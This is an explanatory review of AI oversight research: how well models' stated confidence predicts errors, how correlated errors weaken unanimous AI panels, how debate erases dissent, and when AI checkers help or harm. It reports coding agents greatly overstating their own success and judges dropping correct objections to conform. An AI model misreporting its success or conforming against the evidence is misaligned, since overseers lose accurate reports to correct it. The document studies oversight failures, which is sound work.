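Models also differ widely in how well their stated probabilities match outcomes. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. They scored stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner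 on a given day, so the test puts unusual weight on admitting ignorance.

### Agents and robots

Confidence has been a weaker guide to long tasks than to single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then had the same models estimate whether the finished code was right. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average, but only 35% of its attempts succeeded. Across three models, the estimates had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64, whether the models gave them before or after the work. Similarly, in a small comparison of two older models over 2,004 decisions on four benchmarks, confidence was informative for structured questions but of little use for software engineering.

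The same stated confidence can also correspond to different success rates in different agents. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve running commands on a computer. Two small models overestimated their success rates by 22–41 percentage points, and the larger GLM-5.2 by 13–15. On one task, the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and succeeded 26 times.

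Newer models are better calibrated, but their confidence isn't always better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures better on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. Some of the newest models did worse on GAIA in this respect than their predecessors.

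In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) found that gating a robot's actions by confidence requires a reasonably competent model. They trained classifiers to recognise human activities from video and sensor data, varying the amount of training data. Confidence ranked errors reliably only once accuracy passed about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the data set. On one data set, acting only on the finished model's most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Switching confidence measures changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the choice of threshold mattered far more.

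Even when low confidence identifies the primary's errors, the overseer may be no better on those cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions that ranged from factual knowledge to detecting deception. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time. The best rule for routing questions by confidence raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added almost nine percentage points. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50). Experts might have done better, but they would still have needed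 a way to identify which answers to override.

### Confident errors

Suppose a primary makes 1,000 decisions. It is confident in 900 and gets 98% of those right. It is doubtful about the other 100 and gets 60% right. It therefore makes 18 errors in its confident decisions and 40 in its doubtful ones. An overseer who reviews only the doubtful decisions can correct at most 40 of the 58 errors. Her reviews also would not reveal whether the confident decisions had got worse. Their error rate could rise from 2% to 5%, which would increase their errors from 18 to 45, without changing any of the cases she sees.

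As language models learn to say when they are unsure, confident errors also make up a growing share of the errors that remain. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that the remaining errors are then mostly confident ones, which measures of uncertainty are least able to detect. Models make some of these errors even though they have the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such cases, and *HACK* (2025) finds that they form a consistent group rather than random noise.

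Confident errors aren't always rare. In the coding experiment, 62% of all estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, so a gate that accepted those estimates would have let most failures through. In a worse case, Gaus and colleagues tested a classifier on kinds of activity that were missing from its training data. It could not name these correctly, yet its average confidence was 73.8%, compared with 66.3% on familiar kinds. They think it matched each new activity to the most similar one in its training data.

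### Recalibration, audits and independent signals

Recalibration adjusts confidence to match how often the primary was right in the past. It needs only a record of earlier decisions and their outcomes, and it adds almost no work per case. But standard methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual success rates, don't change how cases rank by confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01, but this could not improve the ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.58. When ranking is that weak, well-calibrated estimates all lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%, so a gate at 70% would send practically everything to review.

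Recalibration can also fail when the world has changed. Doku reset the thresholds for the later film ratings using the previous 5,000 ratings, but with 15% of predictions dropped, the error was slightly larger than without the reset (1.032 against 1.028). Unlike recalibration, retraining the primary can change how the cases rank by confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training raised the AUROC of token-based confidence from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question. Retraining requires access to the model, which a customer of a commercial provider may not have.

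A random audit sends some confident decisions to review regardless of their score, which gives the overseer an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on the primary's confidence. It finds few errors. In the example of 1,000 decisions, checking 45 of the 900 confident ones would turn up 0.9 errors on average, with a 40% chance of finding none. A good estimate therefore takes many reviews. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of confident decisions are wrong, the overseer needs about 300 audited cases without an error.

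To find individual confident errors, the overseer needs a signal that doesn't fail on the same cases as the primary. Suppose a separate checker flags 60% of the wrong decisions among the 900 and 5% of the right ones. The overseer then reviews about 55 more cases and finds about 11 of the 18 errors. She also has to pay to run the checker on all 900.

An independent second opinion is hard to get, and asking the same model again provides only a partly independent one. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a task had succeeded. The share of failed tasks given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell as much on successes as on failures, so recalibration would have worked as well for less money. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude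 Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Combining separate judgements has worked better in some settings. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) covers models that turn questions into database queries. With a target error rate of 30%, agreement between a model's own samples gave no usable threshold. A score that added independent judgements of each query let the system answer 27% of the questions, with an error rate of 24%. On the later film ratings, Doku trained five versions of his model from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. Dropping the most disputed quarter of predictions reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, whereas using the count of ratings had increased it. But Gaus and colleagues gained almost nothing from a group of three models, whose decisions about when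 the robot should act matched those of a single model's confidence score 99.5% of the time.

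## What does unanimity tell the overseer?

When the primary is a panel, the overseer can see how its members voted. A unanimous vote supports the decision less if the members often make the same mistakes, even though it looks like the best support a decision can have.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of votes

The case for trusting agreement goes back to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of its kind. When a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is more likely than not to be right and errs independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

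If seven members are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 96.7% of the time. A unanimous vote is even stronger evidence. If two options start out equally likely, each vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so seven matching votes bring them to 4⁷, or 16,384 to one.

The odds multiply like this only if the errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say the independence premise is "notoriously violated". They start from more defensible premises and prove that large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

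A formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors weaken a panel. Let k be the number of votes and φ the mean correlation between pairs of members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always err on the same cases. If v is the variance of one member's errors, the average over k members has a variance of

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

An average over n independent members would have a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

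n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

and this n is the effective number of votes. Seven votes with φ = 0.66 are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.66), or about 1.4. More members would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/φ, which here is about 1.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The mean correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

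All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where any model dissented.

The effective number measures redundancy and can't be converted into a probability that the panel is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and that a panel with an effective number of 3.5 isn't interchangeable with three or four independent judges.

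### The paradox of unanimity

A small chance of a shared fault can make a long run of matching votes less convincing than a short one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work this out with Bayes' rule. Suppose two options are equally likely at the outset and each voter is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes every voter give this particular answer, whether or not it is true. Otherwise their errors are independent. After n unanimous votes,

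P(answer is right) = (0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ) + 0.02)

The 0.01 in the numerator covers the case where the fault happens to produce the right answer. The denominator contains 0.02 because the fault is equally likely under either option.

| Unanimous votes | Confidence if errors are independent | Confidence with a 1% chance of a fault | Chance that the fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
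| 1 | 80% | 79% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92% | 16% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 68% | 64% |

A unanimous answer is most likely to be right when there are four voters. Twenty sound voters would all find the right answer only 1.2% of the time, which is about as rare as the fault, so twenty matching votes are a strong sign of the fault. If wrongly deferring is as bad as wrongly overruling, an overseer who is right 90% of the time and unaffected by the fault should defer to four or ten unanimous voters but overrule twenty. But if one of the twenty had dissented, she could rule out the fault and be practically certain that the other nineteen were right.

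Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups, using error rates from eyewitness experiments. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses agree. They also see sense in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Capital cases usually had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance.

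Confidence keeps falling only if the fault removes all connection between the votes and the truth. If faulty votes still carry a little information, confidence falls for a while and then climbs. Unanimity is also less surprising when some questions are easy. Kohli's nine models all gave the right answer on 29% of the pairs, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have done so on about 3%. A large unanimous AI panel is therefore not suspicious in itself, but the chance of a shared fault still limits how much confidence any number of votes can justify.

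### How often models share wrong answers

Language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

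Newer models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation of their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

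A good panel needs accuracy as well as independence. Five smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave more independent evidence, equivalent to 2.8 votes, but their majority was right in only 70.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three stronger models. Adding the five to a panel of six strong models doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%.

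Shared errors can make a panel less accurate than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not be used to tell which one.

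Full agreement was more reliable than the majority vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. One of the five questions referred to a document the models had not seen.

How far an overseer should trust unanimity also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work.

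| Test | Panel's most common answer right | Unanimous answers right | Unanimous but wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

A panel is unanimously wrong only when all its members give the same wrong answer. This is less likely in mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number, than in multiple choice, where there are only a few options. Liu also found that panel members shared habits on GPQA, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. The panel did poorly on GPQA overall, and a stronger one might be more reliable when it agrees.

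Repeated samples from one model are less independent than votes from different models. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples, compared with 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. At 0.68, seven samples are worth about 1.4 independent votes. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, where the model did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

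Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76–0.78 between the models but 0.52–0.60 between each model and the experts' agreed labels. The human raters had agreed less with each other than the models did, so some of the labels were probably debatable.

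### When one vote can change the outcome

An overseer who can override can change any decision. If she can only replace one member's vote with her own, she can change the outcome only when that vote decides it.

To prove this, take a panel with an odd number of members, k, that chooses between A and B by majority vote. Let s be the number of votes for A. The panel chooses A if s is at least (k + 1)/2 and B otherwise. Replacing one vote changes s by at most one, so it can change the outcome only if s starts at (k + 1)/2 or (k − 1)/2, where the sides differ by one vote. In either case, switching one vote from the winning side to the other does change the outcome. With seven members, a replacement can therefore matter at 4–3 but not at 5–2, 6–1 or 7–0.

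On a panel with an even number of members, the result depends on how the panel treats ties. Suppose six judges accept or reject a piece of code, and a tie means rejection. Replacing one vote can turn a 3–3 rejection into an acceptance, or a 4–2 acceptance into a 3–3 rejection. It can't change a 4–2 rejection, because a tie would still be a rejection. Shu (2026) proves both cases in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*.

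Shu had seven models judge 3,241 pieces of code. The panel was wrong in 38% of the 525 pivotal cases, where a single vote could change the outcome, and in 14% of the rest. But the rest contained 370 of its 569 errors, so changing one vote could not have corrected most of them. An overseer who can override the panel could correct those errors too, but she would need to know where to look. A narrow vote is a useful clue, provided she can still see the panel's disagreements.

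### How debate hides disagreement

Panels often discuss a case before they decide, and this can remove disagreement without removing errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first voted blind. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. Running the code against a full set of tests showed which verdicts were right.

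On the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time in the blind vote, 95.2% after one round of debate and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the blind vote, 24 decisions were wrong, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of them. After three rounds, 22 decisions were wrong, and all of them were unanimous. Before the debate, ten cases were pivotal, meaning that one vote could change the decision, and replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test run corrected two decisions. After three rounds, no pivotal cases remained, so the same replacement could not change any decision.

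The judges might have persuaded one another with good arguments. Shu tested this by repeating the second vote under other conditions and comparing the results on 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges received before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind first vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Only a request to take a careful second look | 83.6% |
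| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | about 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasoning | about 94% |

Unanimity rose by 51 points in the full debate, and a second look without any peer influence produced about 40 of them. Seeing the real verdicts added about six points, and seeing the reasoning added another four. Arguments were limited to 400 characters, and longer ones might have had more effect.

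Peers influenced which way judges moved. In the real debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. When judges were shown random verdicts, which contained no information about the code, 89.5% did. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most of the others had accepted the code.

The debate results come mainly from easier cases. Shu dropped a piece of code from later rounds if any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 pieces in the first round of debate. Of these, 31.1% had been pivotal in the blind vote, compared with 3.7% of the rest, and the panel had been right on 70.8% of them, compared with 92.0% of the rest. Comparing the blind vote on all 600 with later votes on only the remaining pieces would therefore exaggerate the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. One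 judge's reply lacked a readable verdict in 256 of the 277 cases. Among the other six judges, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% on the 298 pieces that remained through all rounds.

This loss also affects how useful the hidden disagreement would have been. Among the 291 easier cases, split votes were wrong 9% of the time and unanimous votes 7%, so dissent was a weak sign of error even before the debate. Across all 600, the blind panel was wrong in 35% of pivotal cases and 15% of the others. Only ten of the 98 pivotal cases lasted through every round, so the experiment provides little evidence about how debate affects the cases most likely to need an overseer.

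In a smaller test on 141 MATH-500 problems, one round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### When unanimity should raise the bar

To apply the rule for overriding, the overseer needs to know how often unanimous votes are right on similar cases. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent of the panel's. When Liu's four models agree on a MATH-500 problem, their answer is right 99.5% of the time, so she should override it only if leaving a wrong answer is more than 22 times as bad as overriding a right one. When they agree on a GPQA question, their answer is right 76.9% of the time, so she should override it even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

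Unanimity deserves the most weight when members vote blind, their errors have little in common and the panel has a good record on the subject. In that case, an overseer with limited time should start with the split votes. On MATH-500, Liu's panel split on about 15% of the problems and made about 20 of its 22 errors on those.

A panel with members from several companies doesn't necessarily meet these conditions. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies, and when Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Members can also share a fault because they rely on the same information. If they all read the same incorrect document, their agreement is mostly evidence that they read it.

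Unanimity should raise the bar for an override only a little when the votes are repeated samples from one model, or when members have already discussed the case or taken a second look. The overseer should ask for the original blind votes. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, when samples disagreed, the system searched for evidence and answered again, and its consensus was wrong more often when it took more rounds to reach.

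Unanimity also shouldn't deter an overseer who has a decisive fact that the whole panel lacks. Twenty forecasters who haven't heard about the professor's broken leg are no more convincing than one. Agreement on an action doesn't show that the action is allowed, which matters when the primary system is a group of AI agents.

If the overseer discounts a panel's unanimity, the panel still has roughly the credibility of one of its members. The discount doesn't make the decision suspect, and to override it she still needs a reason to think she is more likely to be right.

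An overseer can't tell from the votes alone how reliable a unanimous panel is. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns of agreement and disagreement to estimate how far to trust each model, without knowing any correct answers. The method has to leave out unanimous questions because they don't distinguish one model from another. An overseer therefore needs some unanimous decisions with known outcomes, for instance from a random audit.

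She can also challenge the panel's answer. Wang and colleagues had their system search for evidence against each unanimous answer, then asked the model to answer eight more times with that evidence in view. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Even at the most favourable ends of those ranges, the challenge would overturn about 27 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and about 21 of the 646 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to review the case, but not enough to justify an override.

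## When do AI checkers correct more answers than they spoil?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that language models often became less accurate when they rechecked their own reasoning. Over two rounds of rechecking, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, so it must have spoiled more answers than it corrected.

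Experiments from 2026 compare other kinds of AI checker with this kind of self-review, and several of them count rescues and regressions separately.

### Overriding a majority vote

Ma and Zhang tested checkers on 150 problems from five mathematics competitions, using three open reasoning models: R1-8B (a small model from DeepSeek), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The primary system's answer was the most common one among 16 responses from a single model. Eight further attempts served as the overseer and replaced that answer only if at least a set number of them agreed on a different one. Ma and Zhang tried thresholds of five, six, seven and eight.

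The eight attempts came from one of three sources: the same model reasoning through the problem again, the same model writing programs that a computer then ran, or a different model reasoning through the problem. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Agreement required | Same model reasons again | Executed programs | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
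| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Repeated reasoning did little harm because it overrode only 1% of votes at the loosest setting and none at the two strictest. When the original vote was wrong, the new attempts usually split between several answers (60% of cases) or agreed on the same wrong answer (31%).

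When five executed programs had to agree on an override, they corrected 2.81 answers and spoiled 0.67 per 100 cases. Requiring six to agree eliminated the spoiled answers and reduced corrections only slightly, to 2.59. Corrections fell to 2.52 and then 1.70 at the two strictest settings. Many programs gave no usable answer, and a single failure prevented a unanimous override.

A more accurate model corrected 9.04 answers and spoiled about 0.4 per 100 cases at the five-of-eight setting, but corrected only 0.52 and spoiled 0.2 at eight of eight. A less accurate model spoiled more answers than it corrected at the two loosest settings and corrected slightly more than it spoiled at the two strictest, but none of its four results is distinguishable from zero.

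All of these checkers could propose new answers. A checker that could only choose among the original 16 responses could have corrected at most 43% of the wrong votes, because in the other cases none of the responses had the right answer.

### The stronger model alone

The gains from a more accurate checker look less impressive when compared with that model's score alone. When Qwen3-30B checked R1-8B and needed five of eight attempts to agree, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a simple vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B attempts was right 84.0% of the time. Producing R1-8B's 16 responses therefore used extra computation without improving accuracy.

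The override rule keeps the primary's answer by default, which is a mistake when the primary is the weaker model. A stricter rule leaves more of the primary's errors in place. When overriding R1-8B required all eight of Qwen3-30B's attempts to agree, the combination scored 13.6 points lower than Qwen3-30B's own eight-attempt vote.

The most promising pair was gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its checker. At five of eight, it reached 86.0%, versus 84.2% for Qwen3-30B alone with 16 responses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, however, runs from −0.7 to +4.4 points. Ma and Zhang conclude that a developer should consider using the more accurate model directly before adding a checker to a weaker one. They ran both models on every problem, so their results don't rule out savings from a system that calls the stronger model only when the weaker one's votes split.

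When all the responses come from one model, a method that uses extra computation should also be compared with one that uses the same amount. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate responses gave 88.2%.

Ma and Zhang had too few overrides under strict agreement to judge how reliable it is. Unanimous programs overrode the vote on eight distinct problems, unanimous attempts by a more accurate model on five, and unanimous attempts by a less accurate model on two. For more accurate models, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% when seven of eight attempts had to agree to 54% when all eight did. The second figure rests on only five problems, so the drop doesn't show that unanimity makes a checker less reliable. Unanimous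 programs caused no regressions, but that doesn't show they are safe. When the attempts stay the same, a stricter rule can only remove overrides, so regressions may fall simply because the checker acts less often.

### Accuracy on pivotal cases

Even a checker with a good overall record can do harm if it performs badly on the cases it can change. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, isolated this effect with panels of seven answers from one model. Shu marked each answer right or wrong, counted the panel as right if at least four answers were right, and then replaced one of the seven marks with the mark for a checker's answer. This could change the result only in pivotal cases, where three or four of the panel's answers were right.

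The average gain in those cases follows from two possibilities. With three right answers, the panel is wrong, and the replacement corrects it if the checker is right and replaces one of the four wrong answers. With four right answers, the panel is right, and the replacement spoils the result if the checker is wrong and replaces one of the four right answers. In each case, the probability of replacing one of those four answers is 4/7.

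Let q₃ and q₄ be the shares of pivotal cases with three and four right answers, and let a₃ and a₄ be the checker's accuracy in each group. The change in accuracy on pivotal cases is then

G = 4/7 × [q₃ × a₃ − q₄ × (1 − a₄)]

The panel is right in exactly the q₄ cases, so q₄ is its accuracy on pivotal cases. The checker's accuracy on them is q₃a₃ + q₄a₄. With these two facts, the formula simplifies to

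G = 4/7 × (checker's accuracy on pivotal cases − panel's accuracy on pivotal cases)

This is the basic overriding rule's comparison of q with p, restricted to the cases that one vote can decide. It accounts for all four of Shu's main results. In the table, the overall gap is the checker's accuracy on all cases minus the accuracy of a single panel answer, and the gain covers pivotal cases only. Both are in percentage points.

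| Panel and task | Checker | Overall gap | Panel right, pivotal cases | Checker right, pivotal cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +22.0 | 44.1% | 86.4% | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mathematics | GPT-4o mini | −20.9 | 74.5% | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, code | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.8 | 78.6% | 35.7% | −24.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-lite, code | GPT-5.4 | +30.5 | 66.7% | 97.2% | +17.5 |

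GPT-4.1 mini was right on 87% of all the coding cases, about as often as a single answer from the panel it was checking. But on the 14 pivotal cases, it was right only five times, while the panel was right 11 times. The loss of 24.5 points rests on those 14 cases, which came from nine tasks. A checker's accuracy can therefore fall sharply on pivotal cases, but this sample is too small to show how often that happens.

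Shu also took a strong checker and randomly changed some of its correct verdicts to wrong ones until its overall accuracy matched the panel's. The weakened checker still gained 11.5 points on pivotal cases, because its errors now had little to do with how hard the question was for the panel. So two checkers with the same overall accuracy can have opposite effects.

An extra answer from the panel's own model did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o mini was right 65.4% of the time overall but only 44.1% of the time on its own panel's pivotal cases, the same rate as the panel. Pivotal cases are those where the model's answers disagree, so another answer from that model is likely to be unreliable too.

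These effects are large, but they apply to a small part of the workload. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 24.2 points on 59 of the 570 cases, which is 2.5 points across all 570.

The harm also depends on the voting method. Shu's original scheme marks each answer right or wrong and counts all wrong answers as votes for the same side. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. Under ordinary voting, the checker contributes its own answer and the most common answer wins. When Shu reanalysed the mathematics panels this way, the loss with GPT-4o mini as the checker shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, which was not statistically significant. A weak checker's wrong answer usually matches nobody else's, so it can't win. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still helped under ordinary voting, adding 15.0 points on the cases where one vote could matter.

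### When to side with a lone dissenter

When a panel splits, the overseer has a specific alternative to consider, but the majority is still usually right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions and then debated them for two rounds. Each model had a different role, and one had instructions to resist conformity. More disagreement remained than in the debates between code judges, and the models were still split two to one on 686 questions at the end. The lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

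He and colleagues trained a small statistical model built from decision trees to estimate the probability that the dissenter was right. Its 22 inputs described each debate, including how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning, who changed position and whether the dissenter introduced new arguments. The model overturned the majority only when that probability passed a threshold. They compared this rule with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which read the whole debate and ruled on it.

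| Rule | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Share of flips correct | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o rules on the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 |
| Trained rule | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 |

GPT-4o's flips were correct more often than indiscriminate flips, so the debates gave it some useful information, but its wrong flips still outnumbered its correct ones. It found 40% of the dissenters' right answers, compared with 22% for the trained rule. He and colleagues attribute its losses to blind spots it shares with the debating models. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the trained rule had a threshold that let it leave doubtful cases alone and GPT-4o didn't.

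GPT-4o also scored the quality of the arguments, and these scores made up eight of the trained rule's 22 features. Without them, the rule still made 32 correct flips and seven wrong ones, so most of its success came from the features describing how the models behaved during the debate.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably optimistic. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions they scored, and they warn that this may have fitted the thresholds to chance. A single threshold for all six gave a gain of 1.1 points. The count of wrong flips may overstate how many right answers were spoiled, because it includes every flip that failed to produce a right answer, even if the majority was already wrong.

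### Is checking easier than answering?

Hope for AI checkers rests largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Solving an equation can take many steps, but checking a proposed solution may only require substituting it back in.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this in mathematics. Eight models wrote questions, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest, but every model's critiques agreed with the reference 88–96% of the time. Even GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, could judge a specific alleged error, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when it replaced the human adjudicators.

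That advantage depends on a critic pointing to a specific error, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. If the error is real, the answer is wrong. If no critic finds an error, the answer may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed one.

Checking is much harder when it requires the same skill as answering. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had given that answer itself. To check whether a scan shows a lesion on the left, a model has to read the scan again, and is likely to misread it in the same way. When the models answered again without seeing the earlier answer, they made the same error 79% of the time.

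A more specific check worked better. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the smallest visible difference between the answer it had accepted and a rival one. A fresh copy of the model, which hadn't seen either answer, then looked for that difference, and the acceptance was kept or withdrawn based on what it saw. This withdrew 2,809 acceptances of wrong answers and 1,064 of right ones. But withdrawing an acceptance doesn't supply the right answer. When models revised their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. A fuller version of the specific check left accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the loss but barely improved accuracy.

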